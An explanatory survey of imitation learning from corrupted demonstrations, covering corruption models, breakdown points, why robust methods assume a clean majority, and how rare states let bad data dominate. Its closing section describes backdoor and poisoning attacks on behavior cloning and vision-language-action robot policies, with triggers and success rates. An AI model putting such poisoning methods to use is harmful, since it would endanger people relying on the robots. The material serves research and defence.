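# Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations: The Clean-Majority Assumption and What Happens Without It

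## Learning from demonstrations, and how demonstrations go wrong

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of a person or another program doing it, such as a person driving or guiding a robot arm. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for the field. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for them. Much of imitation's appeal is that it needs no reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that it is often simple to show a robot how to grasp something and hard to write a reward function that produces the same grasp. Engineers have used imitation for self-driving cars, helicopters and robot arms, and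 training language models on human text also fits the definition.

The drawback is that the system depends heavily on the recordings. If it learns from nothing else and some of them show the task done wrongly, it has no independent way to detect the errors.

Hussein, Crowe and colleagues taught a real robot to make tea in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. The state in such a task is the situation at one moment, including where the gripper, kettle and cup are, whether there is a tea bag in the cup, and how full the cup is. The action is what the robot does next, such as moving the gripper two centimeters to the left or tilting the kettle. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A demonstration is a recording of a person's attempt at the task, stored as a sequence of state-action pairs (s, a). The number of pairs is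 the length of the task, T, which can be large even for a short task. If a robot chooses an action ten times a second and takes two minutes to make tea, T is 1,200.

### Behavior cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: the state is the input and the demonstrated action is the correct answer. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write the objective in its usual form. Out of a class of policies Π, choose the one that minimizes

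(1/N) Σ −log π(aᵢ|sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N state-action pairs in the data. Each term is small when the policy gives the demonstrated action a high probability and large when it gives a low one.

Suppose the data contain 100 moments at which the gripper holds a tea bag over an empty cup. In 80 of them the person drops the bag in, and in the other 20 the person puts it aside and reaches for the kettle. If the policy class is flexible enough, the policy that minimizes the loss gives these actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The loss depends on how often each action was recorded, not on whether the action was correct. Giving the rarer action a much lower probability would raise the total loss, because a recorded action adds 1.6 to the loss at a probability of 0.2 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, and this amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

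Cloning is prone to compounding error even when every demonstration is perfect. The policy trains on states that the demonstrator reached, but it has to act in states that it reaches itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to camera images unlike any in the training data. The next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the one after that more likely still.

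Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task length. Let δ be the probability that the cloned policy picks a wrong action, measured on states from the demonstrations, and let J be the total expected cost of a policy over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. In the version that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the cloned policy π̂ and the demonstrator's policy π* satisfy

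J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²δ.

One factor of T arises because the robot can make a mistake at any of the T steps, so the probability of at least one mistake is at most about Tδ. The other arises because a mistake may take the robot into states that no demonstration covers, where it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly T. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add 0.1 to the expected loss, while the bound allows an increase of 10. The bound is tight, since on some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T.

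The damage depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Suppose the demonstrator could take over after any single wrong action and lose at most u because of it, and the policy's error rate is δ on the states the policy itself visits. Then the extra loss falls to at most uTδ. The value of u is small for a dropped spoon and large for a smashed cup. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to get a low error rate on the states the policy visits. The algorithm runs the learner, records what the expert would do in the states the learner reached, and adds those answers to the training data.

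Quadratic growth in T is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found that cloning with the logarithmic loss above does better than the old analysis implied. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and one set of parameters serves all time steps, the lost reward grows only linearly with T, or not at all when the total reward at stake stays fixed as the task gets longer. Growth can still be quadratic if the learner fits a separate policy to every time step, or if the expert's choices are partly random.

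Compounding errors are a worse problem for robots, whose actions are often continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous actions, a smooth and deterministic imitator can make errors during execution that are exponentially larger in T than its errors on the training distribution. This holds even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. One way to avoid this problem is to commit to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves a related result, that error can compound as 2 to the power T and that chunking reduces this growth.

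Compounding error occurs even with clean demonstrations, but Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, argue from earlier experiments that it becomes negligible in practice once there are enough of them. They add that no such remedy exists for bad demonstrations. More data from the same flawed source only gives cloning a more exact estimate of the flawed behavior. In the tea example, a policy cloned from a thousand times as many recordings would still skip the bag with probability 0.2.

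### Two words with two meanings

Cloning has two well-known related methods. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behavior, then trains a policy to maximize it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as addressing "why" the expert acts, whereas cloning deals only with "how". Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy alongside a discriminator, which classifies state-action pairs as the policy's or the demonstrator's, until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart.

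The word "adversarial" in GAIL names a training game. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives its objective as

min over π, max over D, of E_demonstrations[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the demonstrations. The two opponents are both parts of the learning algorithm, and the demonstrations are the standard by which the game is scored. An adversarial demonstration is something else altogether, namely a recording that shows the task done in a structurally wrong way. Hussein and colleagues stress the difference and observe that GAIL and its relatives have no mechanism for dealing with such recordings. That follows from the objective. If a quarter of the recordings leave out the tea bag, a policy that wins the game perfectly leaves it out a quarter of the time.

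The word "robust" can also mislead. In much of the literature it refers to problems at run time: someone bumps the robot's elbow, the new kettle is heavier than the old one, or the model of the arm is not quite accurate. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) separates the drift caused by a policy's own errors from the drift caused by disturbances and model errors, and builds a controller with one layer for each. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) deals with a policy that may meet different dynamics from those it trained on and can abstain from acting. Neither kind of protection helps against bad training data. A robot could recover from every bump and still serve hot water, because that is what its recordings showed. Robustness to corrupted demonstrations means learning the right policy despite the errors in the training data.

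### Noisy, inefficient, adversarial and poisoned demonstrations

A clean demonstration shows a correct way to do the task, and any other demonstration is corrupted, whatever the cause. Papers use several terms for different kinds of bad demonstrations, not always consistently, and the kind greatly affects what a learning method can do.

Noise is the mildest problem. The person's hand trembles while pouring and some water lands on the saucer, or the joystick registers a twitch as a command. Individual actions are wrong, but the plan behind them is sound. An inefficient demonstration reaches the goal by a wasteful route, as when the person carries the kettle past the cup, comes back, and moves the spoon twice for no reason. Sagheb and Losey mention both problems in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, as noisy inputs and as examples that overshoot the goal. By the definition above, the inefficient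 demonstration is clean because it ends with tea in the cup, but Sasaki and Yamashina are stricter and count unnecessary operations as mistakes along with incorrect ones.

An adversarial demonstration fails to complete the task, which in this case is making tea. Hussein and colleagues give the example of a recording in which the demonstrator leaves out the water or the tea bag. The demonstrator need not be malicious, and the causes they list include fatigue and a lack of knowledge about robotics. Such a recording can be hard to spot from its individual movements, because the reach for the kettle is smooth and the pour is accurate, but a step is missing. A filter that looks for jerky or improbable motions could easily accept it and reject the correct demonstration by the person with the trembling hand.

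A poisoned demonstration is one that an attacker has planted. Someone with access to a shared dataset might add recordings in which the robot makes tea properly unless a red mug is on the table, in which case it pours boiling water on the counter. Liu and colleagues point out that the person or system recording a good performance can also contaminate it, by accident or on purpose, without the demonstrator's involvement. Poisoning describes where a recording came from, so it overlaps with the other categories, as when an attacker plants noise.

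For a learning algorithm, where bad demonstrations come from often matters less than whether they agree with one another. Trembling hands tend to produce scattered corruption, in which the errors go in different directions and partly cancel. Forgotten tea bags produce coherent corruption, in which every bad recording makes the same mistake at the same point, so together they look like a second, consistent way of doing the task. Hussein and colleagues deliberately built coherent bad data for their simulated tests. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, they took a good policy and swapped its two actions, so that the bad demonstrations did the opposite of the right thing in every state.

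### Formal models of corruption

To prove anything about a method, theorists have to specify how the data can be corrupted. Four models of corruption are common. The corruption rate ε is the fraction of the data that is corrupted, and α = 1 − ε is the clean share.

The model closest to ordinary human error has random lapses at each step. The demonstrator mostly follows a good policy π* but with a small probability η does something else:

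π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π*(a|s) + η ν(a|s),

where ν describes behavior during a lapse. Sasaki and Yamashina use a version of this model, and experimenters find it easy to simulate. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), for instance, a random action replaces the chosen one with a set probability. On the video game BeamRider, the method tested there scored about 11,500 with no such noise and about 10,700 when half the actions were random. That is a surprisingly small drop, though it is one game and a method that also learns by playing.

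Lapses do more harm to a learner that has only the recordings, because they carry the demonstrator into states a faultless one would never visit. At a lapse rate of 1% over 200 steps, 99% of the actions come from the good policy, but only about 13% of the demonstrations are free of lapses. If a lapse cannot be undone, only those recordings show how the later stages of the task should go. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to match the clean expert from recordings alone, the number of demonstrations must in the worst case grow roughly as (1 − η) to the power −(T + 2). For 200 steps, that is a factor of about 8 when η is 1% and about 32,000 when it is 5%. This holds even if the learner knows η and ν exactly. If it does not know them, the data may fail to identify the good policy at all.

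They also ran an experiment in which a small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, step by step, by imitating an expert that made errors on 20% of its tokens. After its first error, everything the expert wrote was random. Cloning had learned nothing after more than a million interactions with the expert. The learner reached perfect accuracy when it could ask the same faulty expert for advice in states it had reached itself, and was trained with an objective designed for this purpose. In their theory, too, asking for advice in this way reduces the exponential growth to polynomial growth, but the expert must still be available to answer.

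A second model mixes data from an expert and a non-expert. Write ρ(s, a) for how often a policy produces each state-action pair when it runs. The data then follow

α ρ_expert(s, a) + (1 − α) ρ_non-expert(s, a).

Suppose two people's recordings end up in the same folder, and one of them always forgets the tea bag. That person's mistakes do not change the states the other person visits. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that mixing samples from two policies is different from running a policy that switches between them, and that the two procedures generally visit different states. Their model gives each demonstrator i a separate share αᵢ of good behavior. The earlier *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) uses a single share for the whole dataset and, as Pan and colleagues note, assumes the expert's share is larger.

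The other two models come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, and they put almost no restriction on what a bad sample looks like. In Huber's contamination model, each sample comes from the distribution

(1 − ε) P + ε Z,

where P is the authentic distribution and Z is anything whatever. The mixture of expert and non-expert is the special case in which Z has to be the behavior of some policy. Huber's Z can include pairs that no policy could produce, such as a full cup hanging in mid-air.

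Liu and colleagues use the replacement model, which is even stronger. An adversary chooses any ε-fraction of the expert's N clean pairs and replaces them with arbitrary values.

The replacement adversary is stronger than Huber's because it controls which clean data disappear. Suppose that 1,000 clean pairs include 30 that show what to do when the kettle turns out to be empty, and that ε is 5%. The replacement adversary can change 50 pairs, so it can overwrite all 30 with the instruction to pour anyway, leaving no examples of the correct response. Under Huber's model, clean pairs are lost at random, and on average 28 or 29 of the 30 would remain. Huber's adversary could still outnumber them by placing its own 50 or so samples in the same situation, but the correct response would still be in the data for any method that had some other way to recognize it.

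A replacement adversary can imitate Huber contamination by picking pairs at random and overwriting them with draws from Z. The number of bad samples in Huber's model varies around εN, so the adversary needs a slightly larger ε to match it. A guarantee against replacement therefore also covers Huber contamination, including the mixture of expert and non-expert demonstrations, but a guarantee against Huber contamination may not cover replacement. Results from statistics may not carry over directly, because Huber's model assumes independent samples and successive steps of a demonstration are not independent. Liu and colleagues had to use a different kind of proof for this reason.

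Even a small rate of random lapses η can lead to a large corrupted fraction ε, especially in a long task. In the replacement model, a clean state-action pair has to come from the states that the expert visits. After a lapse, the demonstrator may end up in other states, and pairs from those states count as corrupted even when the action is the right one there.

Liu and colleagues define an adversary that can inspect all the data and replace a fraction ε of it with anything. The only restriction is that ε must be below one half.

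## Why robust methods assume that most demonstrations are clean

The limit of one half exists because a dataset of demonstrations contains states and actions, but no label that marks a recording as correct. Suppose that in 50 of 100 recordings a person puts a tea bag in a cup and adds water, and in the other 50 a person pours water into an empty cup. The task may be to make tea, and half of the people forgot the bag, or it may be to pour a cup of hot water, and half of the people added a tea bag out of habit. The data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot tell from them which half is corrupted.

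An algorithm gets the same input in both cases, so it returns the tea policy with the same probability p in both. It is therefore right with probability p when the task is tea, and with probability at most 1 − p when the task is hot water. At least one of these probabilities is no greater than one half, so no algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance of being right.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) points out that if half the data are real, the fake half may have the same distribution apart from a large shift in its mean, and then the data don't reveal which half is real. An experiment in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) used almost this kind of data. The task is to push a T-shaped block to a goal. The experimenters reflected 80 of the 286 recordings about a vertical axis, so that the block travels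 to a mirror-image goal, and the reflected movements are as physically consistent as the originals. If the experimenters had reflected 143 recordings, the movements alone would not reveal which half was the original.

The argument also applies to groups of unequal size. If 70 recordings include the tea bag and 30 do not, the data fit tea as the task with a clean share of 70% just as well as hot water as the task with a clean share of 30%. An algorithm can measure the split exactly and still have no basis for choosing which group to copy. Assuming that the clean share α is above one half rules out the hot-water explanation, which the data alone cannot do.

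This ambiguity also occurs in practice. The method of Pan and colleagues uses the identity of each demonstrator but no labels for good and bad steps. It estimates each person's share αᵢ of good behavior from the differences between people. In their model, replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ and swapping the good and bad policies produces exactly the same data. Training can therefore end with the scores reversed, so that the best actions are rated worst. To correct this, they ask an expert about a few state-action pairs and flip every score if most of the answers contradict the predictions. They used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well, as expected if the data leave only a single yes-or-no question unanswered.

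The swap argument works only if the learner has no other reason to prefer one policy. Anyone who knows that the robot is supposed to make tea can tell which policy is correct, but that knowledge comes from outside the recordings.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how much bad data an estimator can tolerate by its breakdown point, the smallest corruption rate at which an adversary can drive the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For a finite sample, *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) counts the fewest data points an adversary must replace to move the estimate without limit, and divides by the sample size.

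Suppose that seven demonstrators pour these amounts of water, in milliliters:

195, 198, 199, 200, 201, 203, 204.

The mean and the median are both 200. If a recording error turns 204 into 7,204, the mean jumps to 1,200, and a larger false value would push it higher. The median, which is the fourth value in order, stays at 200.

The median also stays within the range of the true values when three values are false. Four true values remain, so the fourth value in order must lie between the smallest and largest of them, whatever the false values are. If an adversary replaces 195, 198 and 199 with a million each, the median moves from 200 to 204. A fourth false value removes this limit. The list then has three true amounts followed by four values of a million, so the median is a million.

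The breakdown point for these seven numbers is therefore 1/7 for the mean and 4/7 for the median. As the sample grows, the mean's breakdown point shrinks toward zero and the median's approaches one half. Behavior cloning minimizes an average loss, which is why Liu and colleagues wanted to replace the average with a median.

No estimator can improve on the median in this respect if adding 10 milliliters to every measurement also adds 10 to its estimate. Davies and Gather prove this and illustrate it with six numbers: 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, followed by the same three with a huge constant λ added to each. As in the swap argument about recordings, either set of three could be the true measurements. An estimator that resisted three false values would have to stay near 1.5 and near 1.5 + λ at the same time.

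They also point out that the result is fragile. If one of the shifted numbers is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two groups are no longer exact copies, and an estimator that does not break down is easy to define, though it may look artificial. Prior knowledge can also remove the limit. Someone who knows that the cup holds 300 milliliters can cap the estimate at 300, and no amount of bad data will push it higher.

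A policy's probability of adding a tea bag lies between 0 and 1, so no adversary can drive it to infinity. For policies, failure instead means that bad data replaces the right action with the wrong one, and the swap argument gives the same limit of one half.

### Clean demonstrations also have to agree

A clean majority is not enough by itself. In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) present BED, a method for finding bad demonstrations. They assume that correct demonstrations outnumber wrong ones, and that correct demonstrations resemble one another while wrong ones vary. They conclude that the largest consistent group in an unlabeled dataset is the correct one.

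The conclusion fails if there is more than one correct way to do the task. Suppose 60 of 100 recordings are clean. In 35 of these, the person puts the tea bag in before the water, and in the other 25 the water goes in first. The remaining 40 recordings all leave out the tea bag. Although most of the recordings are clean, these 40 are the largest consistent group, so a method that looks for the most common way of doing the task will learn to leave out the tea bag. An attacker could get the same result by adding just 36 recordings of this kind to the 60 clean ones, which would make 37.5% of the data corrupted.

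How a method groups demonstrations depends on how it measures similarity. If it compares the order of the steps, this dataset has three groups. If it compares only what is in the cup at the end, the 35 and the 25 merge into one group of 60, which is larger than the wrong group. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, using a simulated kitchen where a robot had to move a pot. The robot grasped the left handle in 20 demonstrations and the right handle in another 20, and 20 more contained errors. BED picked out all the bad demonstrations because its learned representation put the two grasps together. Other representations split the valid grasps into separate clusters, just as they separated out the errors.

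A test on real tea-making gave a less favorable result. In *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, Hussein and Begum filmed people making tea. Most put in the tea bag before the sugar and milk, but some added it afterwards. Both orders produce a proper cup of tea, but the experimenters labeled the rarer one suboptimal. They then mixed 10 videos of the common order with between one and eight of the rarer order. Their method, which gives low weights to videos that are inconsistent with the rest, gave low weights to every video of the rarer order. In a parallel test, it did the same to every video in which someone had skipped a critical step, such as adding the water. When one set included both rarer-order and skipped-step videos, the weights fell into three separable levels, but the experimenters had fixed the number of groups in advance.

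Wrong demonstrations that agree with each other can also cause trouble, even when they are few. Sojib and Begum tested BED with 20% bad data on a task in which a robot moves a can to a target. When people new to robots gave the demonstrations, BED missed 2 of 30 in which they struggled but succeeded, and 4 of 30 in which they failed. When an expert made mistakes on purpose, it missed 13 of 30. Sojib and Begum explain that the expert's recordings resemble correct ones because the robot still moves efficiently, but toward a different goal. On a block-lifting task, however, BED caught all of the expert's mistakes.

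Language models offer a parallel. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) evaluates methods for detecting a model's errors, including some that treat consistent answers as a sign of correctness. On errors that varied, detectors scored up to about 90%, where 50% is random guessing. The training-free detector that did best on those errors did no better than guessing on errors the model made consistently.

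Clean recordings can be found even when they are a minority, if the corrupted ones don't share the same error. Suppose that 40 of the 100 recordings are clean and all done the same way, while the other 60 are each wrong in a different way. One person forgets the bag, another pours from an empty kettle, a third misses the cup. The clean recordings are then by far the largest consistent group, and a method that searches for agreement can find them. Davies and Gather similarly remark that a statistician may be able to find points lying very close to a straight line even if 99% of the data are noise.

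A median may fail on that dataset. If all 60 people pour too much water, each by a different amount, the errors all lie on the same side of the truth, and the median is too high as well. Whether errors count as scattered therefore depends on the estimator.

Many methods therefore depend on the clean demonstrations forming the largest consistent group, by whatever measure of similarity the method uses. A clean majority guarantees this if all the clean demonstrations agree. If they don't, the condition can fail even when most demonstrations are clean. The condition can also hold when clean demonstrations are in the minority.

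### How papers state and defend the assumption

Most authors nevertheless state the assumption as a clean majority. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* restricts α to values between 0.5 and 1, and calls this "a typical assumption when learning from noisy data". Hussein and Begum have to choose the minimum number of demonstrations that their method can rely on, and they usually set it to half the dataset because they consider a pool with more than half incorrect videos unsuitable for learning. Sojib and Begum call both of their assumptions reasonable when a robot learns from a human demonstrator, and add that learning from unlabeled data is "substantially limited" without a correct majority.

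Sojib and colleagues come closest to using the swap argument to justify the assumption. They write that without quality labels, an algorithm identifies whatever patterns are dominant, so it is more likely to learn poor behavior if poor demonstrations dominate. These defenses explain why a learner needs the assumption but offer little evidence about how often real datasets satisfy it.

Most of the experiments also use datasets in which clean demonstrations are the majority. Liu and colleagues show results for corruption rates of up to 20%, Sojib and Begum for up to 40%, and Hussein and Begum for up to 44%, or 8 bad videos out of 18. Researchers may have to construct such datasets deliberately, as the more recent study by Sojib and colleagues shows. Many of the recordings they collected from non-experts were so heavily corrupted that policies trained on them often never succeeded. For a systematic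 evaluation, they built datasets with an expert majority, such as 40 expert and 30 non-expert demonstrations of making coffee. This is a sensible way to test a filter, but it suggests that the original recordings would often have violated the clean-majority assumption.

Some methods do not assume that most demonstrations are clean. Pan and colleagues compare eight earlier methods and find that five, including plain behavior cloning and GAIL, need most of the data to be optimal demonstrations. Of the other three, one uses confidence labels, another compares the demonstrations with the current behavior of the policy being trained, and the third estimates each demonstrator's skill and treats bad actions as uniformly random.

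### The origin in noisy labels

*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* supports its majority assumption by citing Angluin and Laird's *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), which studies how to learn a yes-or-no rule from labeled examples when a random process flips each label with probability q. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from past inspections. In some of those inspections, officials missed a smuggler's stash, and in others they blamed a traveler for contraband that someone else had hidden in the traveler's luggage.

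The correct rule disagrees with a fraction q of the labels, namely the flipped ones. Now take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travelers. It disagrees with the true labels of those travelers and with the flipped labels of everyone else, so its rate of disagreement is

d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q = q + d(1 − 2q).

If q is 0.2, a rule that is wrong about 10% of travelers disagrees with 26% of the labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 20%. With enough examples, the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. If q is 0.45, the two rates are 46% and 45%, so the gap shrinks from six percentage points to one. The number of examples that suffices in Angluin and Laird's theorem grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is 36 times as large.

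At q = 0.5 the gap disappears, and every rule disagrees with half of the labels. Each label is the toss of a fair coin, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* puts it, and no amount of computing time makes learning possible. Above 0.5, wrong rules fit the labels better than the correct one, and the exact opposite of the correct rule fits best. Angluin and Laird observe that such data are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with an error rate of 1 − q. They note that a learner might in principle detect the reversal if the opposite rule is not among the candidates, but they do not pursue this. They show that the learner can estimate q from the data, given only that q is below 0.5.

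In imitation, requiring a clean majority can be much stricter than necessary when errors are scattered. If a label has only two values, all errors about the same case agree. A robot usually has more than two possible actions, so errors can differ. Suppose that it has ten, and that a fraction q of the demonstrated actions are wrong, spread evenly over the nine wrong choices. The correct action is then the most common as long as 1 − q is greater than q/9, which holds for any error rate below 90%.

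A clean majority may not be enough when errors are deliberate. Angluin and Laird report a result by Kearns and Li for an adversary who chooses both the bad examples and their labels. For a very wide class of problems, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate at or below the share of bad examples. If 40% of the examples are malicious, most are still clean, but the learner cannot be sure of finding a rule that is wrong less than 40% of the time.

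### When the assumption is plausible

Most demonstrations are most likely to be clean when they come from one careful teacher who knows both the task and the robot. Hussein and Begum imagine someone who shows a robot how to make tea ten times and forgets to turn off the oven once or twice, perhaps because of a distraction. One person also tends to stick to one method, so the clean recordings are likely to be similar. A teacher who misunderstands the task is a bigger problem than a distracted one, because the same mistake will appear in every recording. Inexperience with the controls can also spoil most of the data. Sojib and colleagues recruited five non-experts with no technical or gaming background, who had only a brief tutorial before they began.

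Crowdsourced data are harder to judge. Different people tend to make different mistakes, which helps a method that looks for agreement. But they also do the task correctly in different ways, which splits the clean group, and one unclear sentence in the instructions can lead many of them to the same mistake. Charikar and colleagues point out that the same budget may buy either a small, accurate dataset or a large, less reliable one. They consider it plausible that a significant fraction of a large untrusted dataset is good, which is a weaker claim than saying that most of it is good.

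The clean-majority assumption is hardest to justify for data scraped from the internet. Nobody chose the demonstrators or told them what the task was, so assuming that most demonstrations are clean means assuming that common practice is correct. If most drivers in a collection of dashcam videos roll through stop signs, the drivers who stop are the minority and the wrong behavior is the consistent one.

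When the corruption comes from an attacker, its rate depends on the attacker's access to the dataset. If 50 people with verified identities contribute equally, an attacker who controls one of their accounts controls 2% of the recordings. If anyone can open as many accounts as they like, the attacker's share has no such limit. An attacker also has good reason to make the planted recordings agree with one another, so a low corruption rate protects the learner only if the clean recordings agree as well.

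## A majority of what: demonstrations, steps or states

The clean share of a dataset depends on whether we count demonstrations, steps or visits to a particular state, so clean data can be a majority by one count but not by another.

As in the earlier example of random lapses, most steps can be clean when most demonstrations are not. If a person errs at 2% of steps in a 100-step task, 98% of the state-action pairs are clean, but only about 13% of the demonstrations (0.98^100) are. At this error rate, most demonstrations contain an error once the task is longer than 34 steps. In the two-minute tea task, which has 1,200 steps, most demonstrations are clean only if the person errs less than about once in 1,700 steps.

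This count is too strict for small errors, since few people would call a demonstration corrupted because of one twitch of the joystick, but it is about right for errors that ruin the result. Sojib and colleagues use a simulated kitchen task with seven pick-and-place subtasks in a row. If a user botches each subtask 10% of the time, 90% of the subtasks are clean but only 48% of the demonstrations are, which is one reason to filter subtasks instead of whole demonstrations.

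Counting steps can also make a dataset look worse than counting demonstrations, because people who struggle usually take longer. Suppose 70 of 100 people make tea in two minutes and the other 30 need six. At ten actions a second, the 70 contribute 84,000 steps and the 30 contribute 108,000, so 56% of the steps come from the people who struggled. Many of those steps are fine, but behavior cloning gives every step the same weight, so the slow recordings have more influence on the policy than the quick ones.

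A single dataset can satisfy one method's assumption and violate another's. Liu and colleagues assume that an adversary replaces only a limited fraction of state-action pairs, while BED needs correct demonstrations to outnumber wrong ones.

### Local majorities

A policy chooses an action in each state, so it depends on the data about that state. Suppose that 10 of 100 tea demonstrations are corrupted. The kettle is empty in only 11 of the 100, 3 clean and 8 corrupted. In the clean ones the person fills the kettle, and in the corrupted ones the person tips it over the cup anyway. The dataset is 90% clean, but 73% of the evidence about what to do with an empty kettle is wrong.

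A flexible policy trained by behavior cloning copies these proportions and fills the kettle with probability 3/11, or 27%. If kettles are empty as rarely as in the recordings, this causes about 8 failures in 100 attempts. In a home where the kettle is always empty, the policy reaches this state on every attempt and fails 73% of the time. A second state of the same kind later in the task would lower its success rate to 7%.

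The policy does better if the mistake is reversible. Tipping an empty kettle may leave the robot in the same state, where it chooses again. It then needs 3.7 tries on average, but it eventually makes tea. A method that always takes the most common action would tip the empty kettle forever. In such a state, a robust method that follows the local majority does worse than plain cloning, which keeps some probability on the right action.

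How rare a state has to be for this to happen depends on the corruption rate. If a fraction p of the clean demonstrations pass through a state once, and every corrupted demonstration passes through it once and gets it wrong, the wrong actions are in the majority when

ε > (1 − ε) p.

If 10% of demonstrations are corrupted, they can form the majority at any state that fewer than one in nine clean demonstrations reach. If 1% are corrupted, the threshold is one in 99. This is a worst case, because the corrupted demonstrations all have to go wrong at the same state. But long tasks contain many rarely visited states, and in most of them something has already gone slightly wrong.

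A method that judges whole demonstrations may be able to identify the recordings of the eight people who tipped the empty kettle if those people also did other things differently from the majority. Dropping those recordings leaves three examples of an empty kettle, all correct. If the eight behaved like everyone else until they reached the kettle, the rest of their recordings doesn't help to identify them.

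### Struggling users revisit the same states

Sojib and Begum argue that ordinary incompetence makes wrong actions the majority in some states. They criticize Sasaki and Yamashina's method, which moves the policy toward the most common action in each state. Someone who does a step correctly moves on to the next state, but someone who gets it wrong often ends up back in the same state and tries again, adding another wrong action with each failure. If nine people grasp a spoon at the first attempt and a tenth closes the gripper too early 12 times before succeeding, the data contain 10 correct actions and 12 wrong ones, although nine of the ten people never made the mistake.

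Hesitation has a similar effect. Sojib and Begum recorded 20 steps a second, so a user who holds the gripper still for three seconds while working out the controls adds 60 examples of doing nothing.

Researchers replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with flawed ones and trained a version of behavior cloning with memory of earlier steps. When the replacements came from users who struggled but finished the task, a real robot's success rate fell from 100% to 0% at picking up a spoon and from 100% to 20% at closing a drawer. In simulation, success at placing a nut on a peg fell from 57% to 25%. When the replacements contained deliberate mistakes instead, success did not fall on the drawer task and fell only to 45% on the nut task, but it fell to 10% on the spoon task.

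These results fit the argument about revisited states but do not establish it, since a struggling user's recordings differ from an expert's in many other ways. Sojib and Begum also ran Sasaki and Yamashina's method on data from users who failed the task, and it never succeeded more than 22% of the time. However, the method used a simpler policy without memory, and they did not tune it. It also did worse than plain cloning on three simulated walking and running tasks, scoring about 2,400 against 4,400 on one of them. The errors in those tasks were random actions at arbitrary moments, not confused users returning to the same state, so something else must explain at least part of the method's poor results.

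### Backdoors

An attacker can choose a rare state to target. In a backdoor attack, some training examples tie bad behavior to a trigger, such as the red mug in the earlier example. If nobody else's recordings contain a red mug, the attacker's recordings are the only evidence of what to do around one, however small their share of the dataset. The policy still learns normal behavior from the clean recordings, so a test without the trigger shows nothing unusual.

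Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, tried this on a driving game. They added a small red square to some of the images in which the demonstrator was accelerating and left every recorded action unchanged. With 2.31% of the dataset marked, the square made the cloned policy accelerate about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on unmarked images. Without the square, the two policies scored almost the same, 839 and 841.

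All the demonstrations in this experiment still show correct driving, so the clean share, judged by the actions, is 100%. But they contain a false association between the square and accelerating, which a filter that looks for wrong actions cannot detect.

The harm also depends on the state in which the trigger appears. Accelerating is harmless on a straight road, but doing so into a sharp bend can take the car off the track, into states that no demonstration covers. An attacker limited to 100 appearances of the square lowered the score from 833 to 795 by showing it at random moments, and to about −4,700 by showing it when the policy was almost certain of some other action. Kalra and colleagues did not test any defenses.

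Researchers have built similar attacks on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is a state, namely an unusual starting position of the robot arm. The attacker can alter the real-world recordings used for fine-tuning but has no access to the model or its training. When the arm starts in the trigger position, a robot that should put an object in a bin might miss the bin or drop the object on the way.

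Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the data for such a model. In simulation, the robot carried out the attacker's task 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present, and succeeded at ordinary tasks 95.2% of the time. But this attacker also controls the training. Huang and colleagues explain that at low poisoning rates the clean data tend to interfere with learning the backdoor, so they train on the two kinds of data separately and merge the results. An attacker who could only add recordings to someone else's dataset could not do this, and might need to poison more than 1%.

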